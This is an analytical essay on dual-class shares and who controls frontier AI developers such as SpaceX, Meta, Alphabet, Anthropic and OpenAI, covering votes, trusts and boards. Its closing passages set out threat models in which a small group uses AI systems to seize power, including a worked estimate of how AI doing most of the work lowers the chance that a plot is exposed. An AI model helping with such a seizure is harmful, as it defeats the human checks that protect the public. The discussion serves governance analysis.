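Adams and Ferreira make a criticism that matters more for policy, which is that the ratio of insiders' votes to their ownership rises both when they have more votes and when they own less. If a founder with 60% of the votes cuts a 40% stake to 20%, the ratio doubles from 1.5 to 3 even though the founder's votes haven't changed. The study doesn't separate the two effects, so low ownership may explain the bad acquisitions. That would again favour requiring a minimum stake over capping votes.

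Researchers also disagree about whether controllers invest too much or too little. *Incentives vs. Control*, an early version of the work by Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, linked voting control to slower sales growth and lower spending on capital projects, research and advertising. Both findings can be true, since a company can invest little and still choose its investments badly.

Kim and colleagues found that in mature dual-class companies with weak sales growth, investment responded less to the available opportunities than in single-class companies. One explanation is that a founder who built a factory or a product line may be reluctant to shrink it when demand falls.

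Unequal votes may sometimes improve investment. Bauguess and colleagues studied companies that switched to unequal votes. Where insiders then sold at least 2% of the equity, profits and capital spending rose, and the companies sold businesses outside their main line of work. The researchers argue that owners are more willing to take sensible risks when they have less of their wealth in one company.

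### Do unequal votes produce more innovation?

The case for founder control rests largely on the claim that it helps companies pursue long-term projects, which researchers usually measure by patents. Kim and colleagues compared companies that changed their voting structure with companies that kept theirs. Their main sample has 186 switches to unequal votes and 224 switches to equal votes between 1971 and 2022. Citations to a company's patents rose after it adopted unequal votes and fell after it abandoned them, and both effects grew over time. Much of the increase came from companies that began to produce cited patents, rather than from already inventive companies producing more of them.

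Their explanation starts with work that is valuable only inside one company. Suppose a founder could spend five years building a system that no other employer would want. With equal votes, shareholders could replace the founder once the system worked, and a founder who expects this has less reason to build it. Unequal votes remove that risk. The theory treats the private benefits of control, which critics want to reduce, as part of the founder's reward for the work. The effects were concentrated in industries whose equipment and workers are hard to use elsewhere, which supports the theory.

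Before the switches, patent citations at the two groups of companies followed similar paths, which makes it less likely that the switchers were already becoming more inventive. But a founder planning a big research programme might secure voting control first. The patents would then result from the research plan, and the company might have produced them even without the founder's control.

Comparisons of newly listed companies also find a benefit, though a narrower one. In *How Dual Class Share Structures Affect Innovation*, Baran, Forst and Via (2018) matched dual-class and single-class companies that had similar patents pending when they listed. The dual-class companies later filed more patents, which received more citations, but only if they were short of money. The advantage lasted about five years in this version of the paper and disappeared within ten in a later version, *Dual Class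 Share Structure and Innovation*.

Whether the gains last matters for sunset provisions, and the evidence conflicts even within one research team. In 2019 Kim and Michaely found that innovation at dual-class companies worsened relative to their peers as the companies aged. In the 2026 version, patent output after listing instead rises faster at dual-class companies, especially older ones. A seven-year limit would reduce research only a little if the five-year figure is right, but could reduce it a lot if the newer result is right.

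Other studies mostly point towards a benefit. *The innovation effect of dual-class shares* (Cao, Leng and colleagues, 2020) examined 362 dual-class companies and found gains in high-tech sectors and at companies exposed to takeovers. *Dual Class Shares and Firm Valuation* (Lel, Netter and colleagues, 2025) reports that banning dual-class shares reduced research output in the long run. Liang found that dual-class companies with sunset provisions produced more innovations, but of lower quality.

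Patents are an imperfect measure in all of these studies. Managers decide what to patent, and a heavily cited patent may not lead to a product that people want.

### Deals with the founder's other businesses

There is little systematic evidence on how often founders make one of their companies overpay another. According to the magazine Chief Executive, Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises investors on how to vote, found more transactions involving the chief executive at dual-class companies. A count of transactions does not show whether the terms were bad, because it would include renting an office from the founder at the market price as well as buying the founder's failing start-up.

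The known abuses are individual cases. Even Corporate Board Member's *In Defense Of Dual Class Shares* concedes that Conrad Black used unequal votes to enrich himself when he ran the newspaper group Hollinger International. Prosecutors charged him with fraud for diverting the company's assets. Criminal law covers diversion like that but seldom covers deals priced in the controlling shareholder's favour.

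Even without extra votes, a founder can arrange a deal between two companies they lead. Tesla has one vote per share, and Elon Musk owned about a fifth of it in 2016, when it bought SolarCity, a solar-panel company he chaired, for about $2.6 billion. Shareholders sued, and the Delaware courts found the price fair, although the trial judge criticised Musk's involvement in the negotiations.

### Do votes keep chief executives in their jobs?

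Adams and Ferreira find that chief executives do not last longer at dual-class companies than at others, which is evidence against critics' usual assumption that dual-class shares entrench founders. They studied 3,290 American companies that listed between 2000 and 2025, 466 of them with unequal votes. They estimated how many of the first ten years after listing a chief executive could expect to serve, allowing for those still in the job.

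Chief executive tenure was 6.5 years at single-class companies and 6.2 at dual-class ones, a difference that chance could explain. Among founders who were chief executives, the gap between the two groups was only seven weeks. But founders served 1.1 years longer than other chief executives, a statistically significant difference. Long tenure therefore seems to come from having a founder in charge rather than from unequal voting rights.

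Aran, Broughman and Pollman (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *CEO Turnover at Dual-Class Firms*, which compared 79 venture-backed dual-class companies with single-class ones. The typical chief executive lasted 6.6 years after a dual-class listing and 4.3 years after a single-class one, though an update narrowed this to 5.6 against 4.4. The gap arose because more of the single-class companies were acquired. Chief executives resigned or were replaced by their boards at about the same rate in both groups. In both, those with the worst shareholder returns lost their jobs about twice as often as those with the best.

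Chief executives with less than 5% of the votes had a 21% chance of leaving in any year, compared with 9% for those with more. Above about 10%, extra votes made little difference to that chance. If votes cause this pattern, cutting a founder's share of the votes from 60% to 20% would not make the founder much easier to replace, but the sample is too small to settle this.

These findings weaken the entrenchment argument but do not defeat it, for several reasons:

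- Many dual-class companies have no powerful founder. In a study of listings from 1988 to 2017 that Adams and Ferreira describe, the chief executive held less than a tenth of the votes at nearly 60% of them.
- The cases that worry critics most are rare and recent. Adams and Ferreira could confirm only 21 founders who were still chief executive 11 years after a dual-class listing, and eight after 15 years.
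- A founder can step down and keep control, and Aran and colleagues found that former chief executives of dual-class companies were more likely to remain as officers, and more often returned to the top job.
- When a dual-class company replaced its chief executive, its share price tended to rise, which did not happen at single-class companies. Investors may have thought that the change was overdue.

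An older study also points the other way. Smart and colleagues found that dual-class companies of the 1990s, many of them controlled by a corporate parent, replaced their chief executives slightly less often than single-class companies did, and that poor profits made less difference to the decision.

Founders sometimes leave because their companies need investors' money. Adam Neumann had supervoting shares at WeWork, the office-rental company, but gave up the chief executive's job in 2019 after investors rejected its planned listing and it began to run out of cash. Aran and Pollman say in *Ousted* that a substantial number of founders have been forced out or pushed to step down. A founder whose company makes large profits faces much less pressure of this kind.

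### Harm to people outside the company

Nearly all research on dual-class shares is about how they affect investors. *The Social Costs (and Benefits) of Dual-Class Stock* (Shill, 2023) claims to be the first article to identify the shares' costs to society. No large study seems to compare injuries, product recalls or convictions at companies with equal and unequal voting rights. The closest evidence comes from two studies that use broad measures of social and environmental performance.

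Forst, Chavez and colleagues (2021), in *Excess insider control and corporate social responsibility*, found that dual-class companies performed worse on social responsibility the more insiders' control exceeded their ownership. The link was strongest for treatment of employees and local communities, and weaker at companies with plenty of money. *Is Insider Control Good for Environmental Performance?* (2018) found that dual-class companies did worse than single-class ones on environmental measures. A little extra voting control went with better environmental performance, but a lot went with worse.

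Both findings fit the idea that unaccountable founders care less about outsiders, but measures of this kind often count a company's policies and reports as well as its actual effects. Neither result shows that changing voting rights would alter a company's conduct, because companies with powerful insiders may also be in more polluting industries or have managers who see little value in social programmes.

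Research on pollution has better measurements but does not study unequal voting rights. In *Corporate governance and pollution externalities of public and private firms*, Shive and Forster (2019) used American greenhouse gas data from 2007 to 2016 and found that independent private companies were less likely than public ones to pollute or to incur penalties from the Environmental Protection Agency. Like founder-controlled companies, these private companies do not have to satisfy stock market investors, so the result is mildly encouraging for founder control.

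Knowledge at Wharton's *How a Firm's Ownership Structure Dictates Its Pollution Footprint* reports the opposite pattern, with higher emissions where a few shareholders own much of the company. The explanation is that someone with 20% of a company pays a fifth of the cost of cleaning it up but gets no more benefit from the cleaner air than anyone else. By that logic, a founder with 5% of the equity and most of the votes could clean up a factory mainly at other shareholders' expense. The founder could also refuse to, and nobody could overrule the decision. Unequal votes therefore make the outcome depend more on one person's values, an effect that an average across companies would hide.

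### Meta: virtual reality and AI

Meta is the clearest example of a large company whose shareholders cannot remove its founder. Its virtual-reality division, Reality Labs, lost nearly $58 billion from 2021 to 2024, according to the company's accounts. In October 2022 Altimeter Capital, an investment firm that owned Meta shares, published a letter asking the company to cut staff costs by 20% and limit spending on virtual reality to $5 billion a year. Two days later Meta forecast higher capital spending and said the division's losses would grow. Meta's share price fell by almost two-thirds in 2022, and Kim and colleagues note that investors blamed the dual-class shares for the company's troubles that year.

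Zuckerberg did respond to the falling share price. Meta announced 11,000 job cuts in November 2022 and 10,000 more the following March, and in 2023 it spent about $28 billion on capital projects instead of the $34 billion to $39 billion it had forecast. The share price nearly tripled in 2023. Meta made savings in most of the company, but not in Reality Labs, the project that mattered most to Zuckerberg, which lost $16 billion that year, more than in 2022.

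An ordinary board would probably have limited that project. Salesforce, a founder-led software company with one vote per share, came under similar pressure in the same months. Several activist funds bought shares, and one prepared to nominate directors. Salesforce cut a tenth of its staff, gave a fund manager a board seat and disbanded the board committee that looked for acquisitions. Its founder, Marc Benioff, stayed as chief executive.

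A board might still have let Zuckerberg continue on a smaller scale. Adams and Ferreira describe a model by Jiang and Laux in which a board that puts shareholders first often gives way to a chief executive with a strong vision, even when it thinks the chief executive is wrong. The board does so because overruling such a person reduces their effort on everything else.

Meta's spending on AI is weaker evidence that the votes mattered. Its capital spending rose from $39 billion in 2024 to $72 billion in 2025, mostly for data centres. Microsoft and Amazon, which both have one vote per share, each spent more than Meta in 2025. Their boards faced the same competition and also chose to invest heavily in AI, so an ordinary board at Meta would probably have approved most of the spending.

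### Meta: privacy and teenagers

In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, fined Facebook (now Meta) $5 billion for violating an earlier privacy order. The settlement also required the board to have an independent privacy committee. The FTC said this would end Zuckerberg's "unfettered control" over privacy decisions. It thus treated his power as part of the problem and limited it without changing shareholders' voting rights.

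Equal voting rights might not have prevented Facebook's violations. The FTC alleged, among other things, that Facebook used phone numbers people had given for account security to target advertising. Twitter did the same while it was a listed company with one vote per share, and paid a $150 million penalty in 2022. Both companies earned their money from advertising, which is a simpler explanation than the voting structure.

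Zuckerberg was more directly involved in a decision about Instagram, which Meta owns. Massachusetts alleges in a 2023 lawsuit that senior staff wanted to keep a ban on filters that imitate plastic surgery because they feared harm to teenage girls. According to the complaint, Zuckerberg rejected the proposal in 2020, saying users wanted the filters and he had seen no data showing harm. Meta disputes the state's account of its conduct and says it bans filters that directly promote cosmetic surgery.

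Any chief executive could have made that decision, since boards rarely rule on individual product features. The votes matter afterwards, because directors can normally dismiss a chief executive who they conclude has repeatedly misjudged safety, while Meta's directors would risk being replaced themselves. The threat of dismissal might make an ordinary chief executive more careful. It might also have no effect if shareholders care mainly about advertising revenue, or even discourage safety measures that would cost money, whereas a founder with secure control is free to accept that cost.

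### When a controller was right

It is hard to prove that founder control has helped a company. Corporate Board Member credits the fashion company Ralph Lauren, which has dual-class shares, with investing early in younger customers and then adapting better than its rivals. But it does not show that shareholders opposed the spending or could have stopped it if all shares had carried equal votes.

Henry Ford's River Rouge factory is a better example because shareholders tried to stop it. Ford Motor began building the factory in 1917. Dissenting shareholders, led by the Dodge brothers, sued over the cost. Shill recounts that the court let Ford build but ordered the company to pay certain dividends. The factory became the largest in the world and perhaps the most advanced, and Ford still makes trucks on the site.

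The same control also let Ford persist in one of his worst decisions. He kept the Model T as the company's main car until 1927, by which time General Motors was overtaking it with newer models. Ford's stubbornness led to both results, and investors in 1917 had no reliable way to get its benefits without the risk of such mistakes.

Ford owned most of his company's stock, so he did not need unequal votes to control it, and he would have borne more than half of the loss if the factory had failed. Based on his current stake in Meta, Zuckerberg's share of the $58 billion lost on virtual reality is about $7.5 billion. Other shareholders bore the remaining loss of roughly $50 billion and did not have enough votes to stop the spending.

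## Who holds the votes at the companies building frontier AI?

One person can outvote all the other shareholders at SpaceX and at Meta. At Alphabet, two founders can do so if they vote together. Anthropic divides control between its seven co-founders and a trust. A non-profit foundation chooses every director of OpenAI.

| Company and controller | Ownership | General votes | Board seats | What would end the control |
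|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX: Elon Musk | About 42% | 82.4% at listing | All | Selling most of his stake; no time limit |
| Meta: Mark Zuckerberg | 13% | 61% | All | Selling about 30% of his stake; no time limit |
| Alphabet: Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Most of a class that makes up 7% of the shares | About 52% together | All, if they agree | Selling a small part of their supervoting shares; no time limit |
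| Anthropic: seven co-founders | Roughly 10% | 50.1%, plus their ordinary shares | Three of seven | Fewer than three founders left in their holding company for 90 days |
| Anthropic: Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | None | Four of seven, one with further approval | No time limit; founders and employees together can overrule it |
| OpenAI: OpenAI Foundation | 26% | Its control does not depend on them | All | No time limit |

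Not every large company that trains AI models has a controller. Amazon and Microsoft both have one vote per share and no majority holder.

### SpaceX: one person, with two routes to the board

SpaceX has owned xAI, which develops the Grok models, since February 2026. SpaceX's Class A shares carry one vote each and its Class B shares carry ten. The classes vote together on most matters, but Class B shareholders alone elect a majority of the board, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Musk controls those seats as long as he has most of the Class B votes, and the remaining seats as long as he has a majority of all the votes.

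The separate Class B election would let Musk sell much more stock before losing control of the board than the ten-to-one ratio alone would. SpaceX had about 13.1 billion shares after its offering, including about 5.8 billion in Class B. Musk's 82.4% of the votes implies that he could vote about 5.3 billion of the Class B shares, and other holders about 0.5 billion. If he sold his Class A shares first, and his Class B shares became Class A when sold, as happens at most dual-class companies, he would keep a majority of all the votes until his stake fell to about 12% of the company. He would still elect most of the board until his stake fell to about 4%, with only 23% of the votes. Both thresholds would be lower if the other Class B holders sold too.

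Musk may not even need to keep 4% in shares that he fully owns. The Class A and Class B shares that he can apparently vote come to about 47% of the company, more than the 42% he is usually said to own. The difference is probably the billion restricted shares that the board granted him in January, which he may be able to vote before they vest. If so, those shares alone would give him more votes than the other Class B holders have, and he could sell all his other shares and still choose most of the directors.

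The pension officials who wrote to SpaceX in May asked it to drop any rule that made Musk's dismissal depend on his own consent. Because Musk picks the directors anyway, such a rule would matter mainly between elections, when directors can normally dismiss a chief executive without asking shareholders. Even a board that a founder has chosen might try to dismiss that founder in an emergency, and a consent rule would remove this last check.

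### Meta and Alphabet

Meta's ten-vote shares make up about 13% of its stock. Out of every 100 shares, those 13 carry 130 votes and the other 87 carry 87, so the ten-vote shares have about 60% of the total. Zuckerberg holds nearly all of them, which accounts for the 61% of the vote that Meta reports he controls.

Selling stock to pay for AI would barely weaken Mark Zuckerberg's control of Meta. The company was considering a record $95 billion share sale in October 2026, according to a headline carried by KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. If a sale increased the number of shares by 6%, the supervoting class would still have 58% of the votes. Meta would have to issue ordinary shares equal to about 43% of its current total before that class lost its majority. It could avoid that loss by selling non-voting stock instead.

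Zuckerberg would also keep his votes if he stopped being chief executive. Meta's annual reports have warned investors that when he dies, control may pass to a successor he has chosen.

At Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, the supervoting class is about 7% of the stock but has 59% of the votes. Out of every 100 shares, about 7 have ten votes each, 48 have one and 45 have none. If the nonvoting shares had one vote each, the supervoting class would have 43% of the total.

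Page and Brin own most, but not all, of that class. Together they have about 52% of the votes, split fairly evenly, so neither can decide a vote alone. When they disagree, the other shareholders decide. They would lose their joint majority if they converted less than a tenth of their supervoting shares into ordinary ones. Both gave up their executive posts in 2019 but stayed on the board, so together they control a company that someone else runs.

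### Anthropic's founder share

Anthropic's founders own far less of their company than Musk owns of SpaceX. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, owned only about 2% before the listing, one of the smallest stakes of any founder and chief executive to take a company public in recent decades, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Shares with ten votes each could not have given the founders a majority for long, because the company keeps issuing stock to pay for computing power.

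Anthropic instead asked its private shareholders to approve a special class of stock for the founders, as The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported. The resulting Class F is the single share with 50.1% of the general vote. The seven founders own it through a limited liability company, and its votes also count in electing every director the trust does not choose.

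The founders are Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish. A majority of the founders who remain decides how to cast the Class F votes. If they cannot form a majority, the Class F votes generally split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). For example, if one founder has left and the other six divide three against three on a resolution that 70% of the Class A votes support, the Class F votes also split 70 to 30, so the other shareholders decide the outcome and the resolution passes.

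The founders also own Class A shares, about 240 million each according to Lichtenberg, which together make up roughly a tenth of the company. If all seven vote those shares the same way, they control about 57% of the general vote in total.

Anthropic's seven founders could give away nearly all of their stock and keep their 50.1% of the general vote. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, and Lichtenberg reports that a founder could give away 98% and still have a say over the Class F vote. If all seven gave away 98%, they would control the general vote with about 0.2% of the company, far below even Bebchuk and Kastiel's "tiny-minority" level.

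Shareholders can sometimes give shares away and still control the votes. Dario Amodei votes the shares held by two charities, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

The Class F share ends once the founders' holding company has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days, so at least five have to leave. If three remain, any two of them are a majority and can cast 50.1% of the votes. Class F has no time limit, and the youngest founders could plausibly hold it for decades.

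When Class F ends, the public will gain less than it would from an ordinary sunset. Class A shareholders will then decide general votes, but the trust will still elect most of the board. Anthropic's directors will also start to serve staggered three-year terms in three groups, KSL reports, an arrangement that was once a popular defence against hostile takeovers. Shareholders who want to replace the directors they elect may therefore have to win votes in three different years.

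### Anthropic's trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds another single share, Class T, which has no claim on profits and no general vote but lets the trust elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, describes the trust as an independent body of financially disinterested trustees. Its role is to help the company balance profit against the purpose in its charter, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

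Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of Delaware company whose directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. The trust goes further than this duty by choosing most of the directors.

Zinner found that, under the final prospectus, the trust needs an additional approval to fill one of its four seats. The founders' share decides three seats, so if the trust can fill only three on its own, neither side can fill a majority of the board without someone else's agreement.

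Vacancies matter for the same reason. In early October the trust had not filled one of its seats, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left six directors, and the charter then in force let the chief executive break ties. A trust can therefore lose its majority simply by being slow to fill a seat.

The trust has places for five trustees, and four of them had been filled when Anthropic listed:

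- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security

None of the trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. This may matter less than it seems, because the trustees' main job is to judge directors, and they can take technical advice. But a trustee who cannot tell whether a safety problem is serious may not know when to replace a director who is ignoring it.

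Trustees choose their colleagues and successors by majority vote. They serve one-year terms, which the trust can renew without limit. Their independence therefore depends heavily on the first trustees, whom the founders helped to select. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

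The trust, which is meant to check Anthropic's founders, must tell the board's nominating committee before it appoints a trustee. Daniela Amodei, a founder and Anthropic's president, sits on that committee. Nasdaq allows an executive to serve there because the trust's power to elect most of the board makes Anthropic a controlled company. Advance notice gives the founders a chance to object to an appointment but does not give them a veto.

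### What the trust and the founders can each block

The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI notes, so they cannot stop the release of a model themselves. They would have to persuade the directors or replace the four they elect. Frazier found no explicit statement in the prospectus of who makes the final decision on releasing a powerful but dangerous model. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members at the time of the October filing were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust had put both on the board.

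Delaware law gives both the founders and the directors chosen by the trust something close to a veto over the largest decisions. Mergers and charter changes normally start with the board, so the trust's directors can stop a proposal from reaching a shareholder vote, and the founders can defeat any proposal that reaches one. A sale of Anthropic would therefore need the support of both.

Day-to-day disputes, however, don't need a shareholder vote, so the founders' 50.1% would not protect Dario Amodei's job. The board could in principle dismiss him on the votes of the trust's four directors. Zuckerberg and Musk face no comparable risk of dismissal.

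### How employees could tip the balance

The founders cannot overrule the trust by themselves, but Mowshowitz concluded that they and the employees together can. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which have no economic value and carry votes only on certain matters.

Before the October filing, outsiders could not tell how anyone might override the trust. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translation of a Wall Street Journal article, described the trust as opaque and its terms as undisclosed. *Anthropic's corporate structure* found nothing in the charter that let other shareholders override the trust, and inferred that the trust's unpublished agreement must contain a way to dissolve it.

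Having some way to overrule the trustees is reasonable, because they answer to nobody and could make a serious mistake. Giving employees a say is better than leaving the decision to the founders alone, because many of Anthropic's staff joined for its stated mission, and they know more about its models than shareholders do.

How much protection employee shareholders provide depends on whether they would oppose the founders, and OpenAI's history suggests they might not. Its board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, on 17 November 2023, and he was back within four days after staff revolted and investors applied pressure. Employees who own stock also have the same conflict of interest as the founders in the cases that matter most, because they lose money if the trust's directors delay a profitable product.

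### Amazon, Google and other owners without votes

According to the final prospectus, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4% after the offering, not counting the extra shares the underwriters bought. With one vote per share, they would probably have been the company's two largest voters. They hold Class N shares, which have the same claim on profits as Class A shares but no vote except where the law requires one.

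(Rijo reported from the October filing's exhibits that Amazon had agreed to cap its stake at 12%. The prospectus figure is higher, so the cap may use a different measure of ownership.)

The companies that bought a total of $26 billion in stock privately alongside the offering also received Class N shares. They were Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chip maker TSMC. Anthropic put about 5% of its stock, as Class N shares, into a fund for public benefit.

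A Class N share normally becomes a voting Class A share when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. Most supervoting shares, by contrast, lose votes when sold. If Amazon sold its whole stake on the market, the new owners would have votes that Amazon never had. Those votes would come out of the 49.9% that Class A shareholders divide among themselves, leaving the founders' 50.1% unchanged.

For now, the non-voting shares make each Class A vote count for more. The public bought 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each, including the underwriters' extra shares, for about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Existing holders supplied only about 24 million of them, according to the pricing announcement (Anthropic, 2026). The buyers own roughly 6% of the company. If a third of the stock is non-voting, they have about 9% of the Class A votes, or 4.5% of the general vote.

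A large investor can have influence without votes. Amazon and Google sell Anthropic computing capacity, and Google had agreed to provide up to $10 billion more in financing, subject to conditions. Zinner notes that suppliers' contracts set out when Anthropic can draw money and what happens if it misses rent, but finds no evidence that any supplier had used those rights to pressure the company. Anthropic had about $900 billion of long-term commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. A supplier's threat to withhold capacity could therefore matter more than a vote, and limits on voting rights would not prevent such a threat.

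### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the corporation and can appoint and remove every director, a power set out in an agreement with California's attorney general. Among these companies, OpenAI is the clearest example of control that doesn't depend on a founder's votes. Co-founder Sam Altman received no shares in the restructuring.

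The foundation's power over the board is wider than that of Anthropic's trust, which elects four of seven directors. The foundation also has more direct power over products through its Safety and Security Committee, which can require changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. Ordinarily, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, after advice from an internal group.

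OpenAI compares less favourably on independence. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board they are supposed to supervise, so they are often supervising themselves. The foundation also gains 26 cents for every dollar the company rises in value, whereas Anthropic's trustees are meant to have no financial interest. That money would pay for charitable work, but it still gives the foundation a reason to favour growth. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors with both roles "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

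OpenAI has taken some steps to deal with this. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. A foundation director appointed in September 2026 attends the commercial board's meetings as a non-voting observer.

Altman's return in 2023 is the main reason to doubt that these formal powers would hold in a crisis. The non-profit board used its legal right to dismiss him, and most of the directors who did so lost their seats. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about safety, so the episode does not show what would happen if directors halted a dangerous model and explained why. Those directors might get more support from staff than the board did in 2023, but investors would have at least as much money at stake.

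OpenAI has been widely expected to list. In June 2026, *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first* (Garfinkle, 2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as competing to go public. If OpenAI listed with its present structure, public shareholders could not elect any of its directors. In practice, shareholders in Musk's and Zuckerberg's companies cannot either, but they would gain that power if the founder sold enough stock. OpenAI's public shareholders would not gain it however much stock the foundation sold, unless the terms tied the foundation's power to appoint directors to a minimum stake.

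### Private Chinese developers

Much less is known about who controls unlisted Chinese developers, because private companies do not publish a prospectus. According to company records reported in early 2025, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, controlled about 84% of the company. He had financed it largely through his own hedge fund instead of selling stakes to outside investors, so he did not need supervoting shares.

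ByteDance, which owns TikTok and develops the Doubao models, has raised much more from outsiders. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, owned about a fifth of the company and was reported in 2021 to have more than half of the votes. He had stepped down as chief executive by then, so his position resembles that of Page and Brin, except that he holds his majority alone. Alibaba disclosed in 2024 that it had bought about 36% of the equity in Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. That figure does not show who has most of the votes, since private investors often negotiate separate rights over the board. Developers that have listed in Hong Kong, such as Zhipu and MiniMax, disclose far more.

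The Chinese state can also obtain influence through a small holding. In 2021 a state-backed entity bought 1% of ByteDance's main domestic subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. The other two can outvote that director, but the government can apply pressure in other ways, including through licences and criminal law. A voting majority therefore protects a Chinese founder much less from the state than from investors.

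## Does frontier AI justify a cap that other industries do not have?

Nobody seems to have proposed a law that would cap founders' votes only at AI developers. The bills before Congress would only require disclosure. American law restricts who can control companies in some industries. At airlines, for example, American citizens must hold at least 75% of the votes. But the law doesn't limit how far a founder's votes can exceed the founder's stake. A cap for frontier AI developers alone therefore needs a reason that does not apply equally to newspapers, car makers and social networks.

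### What critics of founder control ask for

Open MIC's *The Case Against Multi-Class Share Structures for AI* (2026), a brief for investors published in May, shortly before SpaceX listed, comes closest to such a proposal. Open MIC, a non-profit that organises shareholder campaigns at technology companies, argues that AI is too important for a few "founder kings" to govern without answering to investors or the public. It wants guardrails set while companies are still writing the terms of their offerings, because investors have the most leverage then. SpaceX and Anthropic are past that stage, but OpenAI is not.

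Americans for Financial Reform, a coalition that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objects mainly to recent changes in the law. Renta (2025), in *Who Will Control AI?*, its article on the subject, criticises Delaware and Texas for weakening shareholders' rights and the SEC for allowing forced arbitration, but does not ask for a cap on votes. (Renta gives Larry Page and Sergey Brin 90% of the votes at Alphabet. That is roughly their share of the supervoting class, not of all votes.)

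In July an opinion piece in Fortune (2026) urged the SEC to pause OpenAI's listing or attach conditions to it until the company disclosed how its governance could go wrong. Its concern was the non-profit foundation's control of the board, not a founder's voting power.

Academic critics have also stopped short of proposing a cap. Davis (2026), in *Does SpaceX herald a new era of corporate dictatorship?*, calls Musk's position "corporate Caesarism" and insists that every company needs some way to remove a bad chief executive, but does not propose a law. Corporate law scholars Fan and Nguyen compare the structures of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and ask whether those structures can last while the companies compete with each other.

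### Harm to people who never bought a share

Investors can partly protect themselves by paying less for shares in a founder-controlled company, but people outside the company have no such protection. If someone uses an AI system to attack a hospital's computers, patients may be harmed even though they never agreed to the founder's control. Shill calls such harms the social costs of dual-class shares and argues that they make the structure a problem for everyone. The harm can also be financial. The Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy’s Financing Web* (2026) points out that people who own no AI stock would still bear some of the risk of a downturn in the industry.

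Equal votes would not remove these harms, because shareholders may profit from the decisions that cause them. Suppose that releasing a model early would earn a developer $10 billion but carries a 1% chance of doing $2 trillion of damage to outsiders. The expected damage is $20 billion, twice the gain, so the release is bad for society. If courts would make the company pay for only a tenth of the damage, its expected cost is $2 billion and its shareholders gain $8 billion on average, so a board that answered to them might well approve the release.

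Shill divides the harms into "frolics", in which a founder uses the company for personal ends, and "exploits", which serve the business. Other shareholders have a reason to stop a frolic because they help to pay for it, but no financial reason to stop a profitable exploit. A cap would therefore do more about a founder who uses an AI developer to promote a political cause than about one who skimps on safety to win customers. Shill does not propose a cap for either, and wants to preserve the structure's appeal to founders and investors. Shill instead suggests shareholder proposals for frolics and conditions in government contracts for exploits.

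A cap has its clearest advantage over rules on conduct in politics. The Constitution protects companies' political speech, so Congress cannot simply forbid a developer from campaigning for a cause. Shill worries that one person at Meta, or two at Alphabet, can use a company's constitutional rights for personal purposes. A cap on votes would leave those rights intact but require more people to agree before the company used them.

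That concern also applies to other industries. Newspapers, like chatbots, can influence what people believe, and families have controlled newspapers through supervoting shares for decades without any American law capping their votes. The theory of social cost supports treating AI developers differently only if the harm they could do is much larger or of a different kind.

### Power for whoever directs the systems

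The main reason to think frontier AI is different is that it could concentrate power. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which examines how developers use advanced models inside their own companies, warns that developers could gain abilities normally associated with states, such as advanced cyberweapons and intelligence analysis, without the democratic checks that states have. A government might come to depend on a developer's systems for critical work, which would give the developer power that nobody had planned. A small group might also deliberately use the systems to seize power.

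A seizure of power normally needs many people, any of whom can refuse or warn others. Suppose each participant independently has a 1% chance of exposing a plot. With 1,000 participants, exposure is almost certain. If AI systems do most of the work and only ten people take part, the chance falls to about 10%.

The same change would weaken employees' influence inside a developer. Mowshowitz takes Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company's core business plan is AI that helps build better AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals without such AI. If that plan succeeds, leaders will need fewer of the researchers and engineers whose objections they now have to take seriously.

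Power could also concentrate more gradually. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, told Qureshi in an interview that growing inequality and people's weakening ability to understand the world could be as dangerous as an AI-enabled coup.

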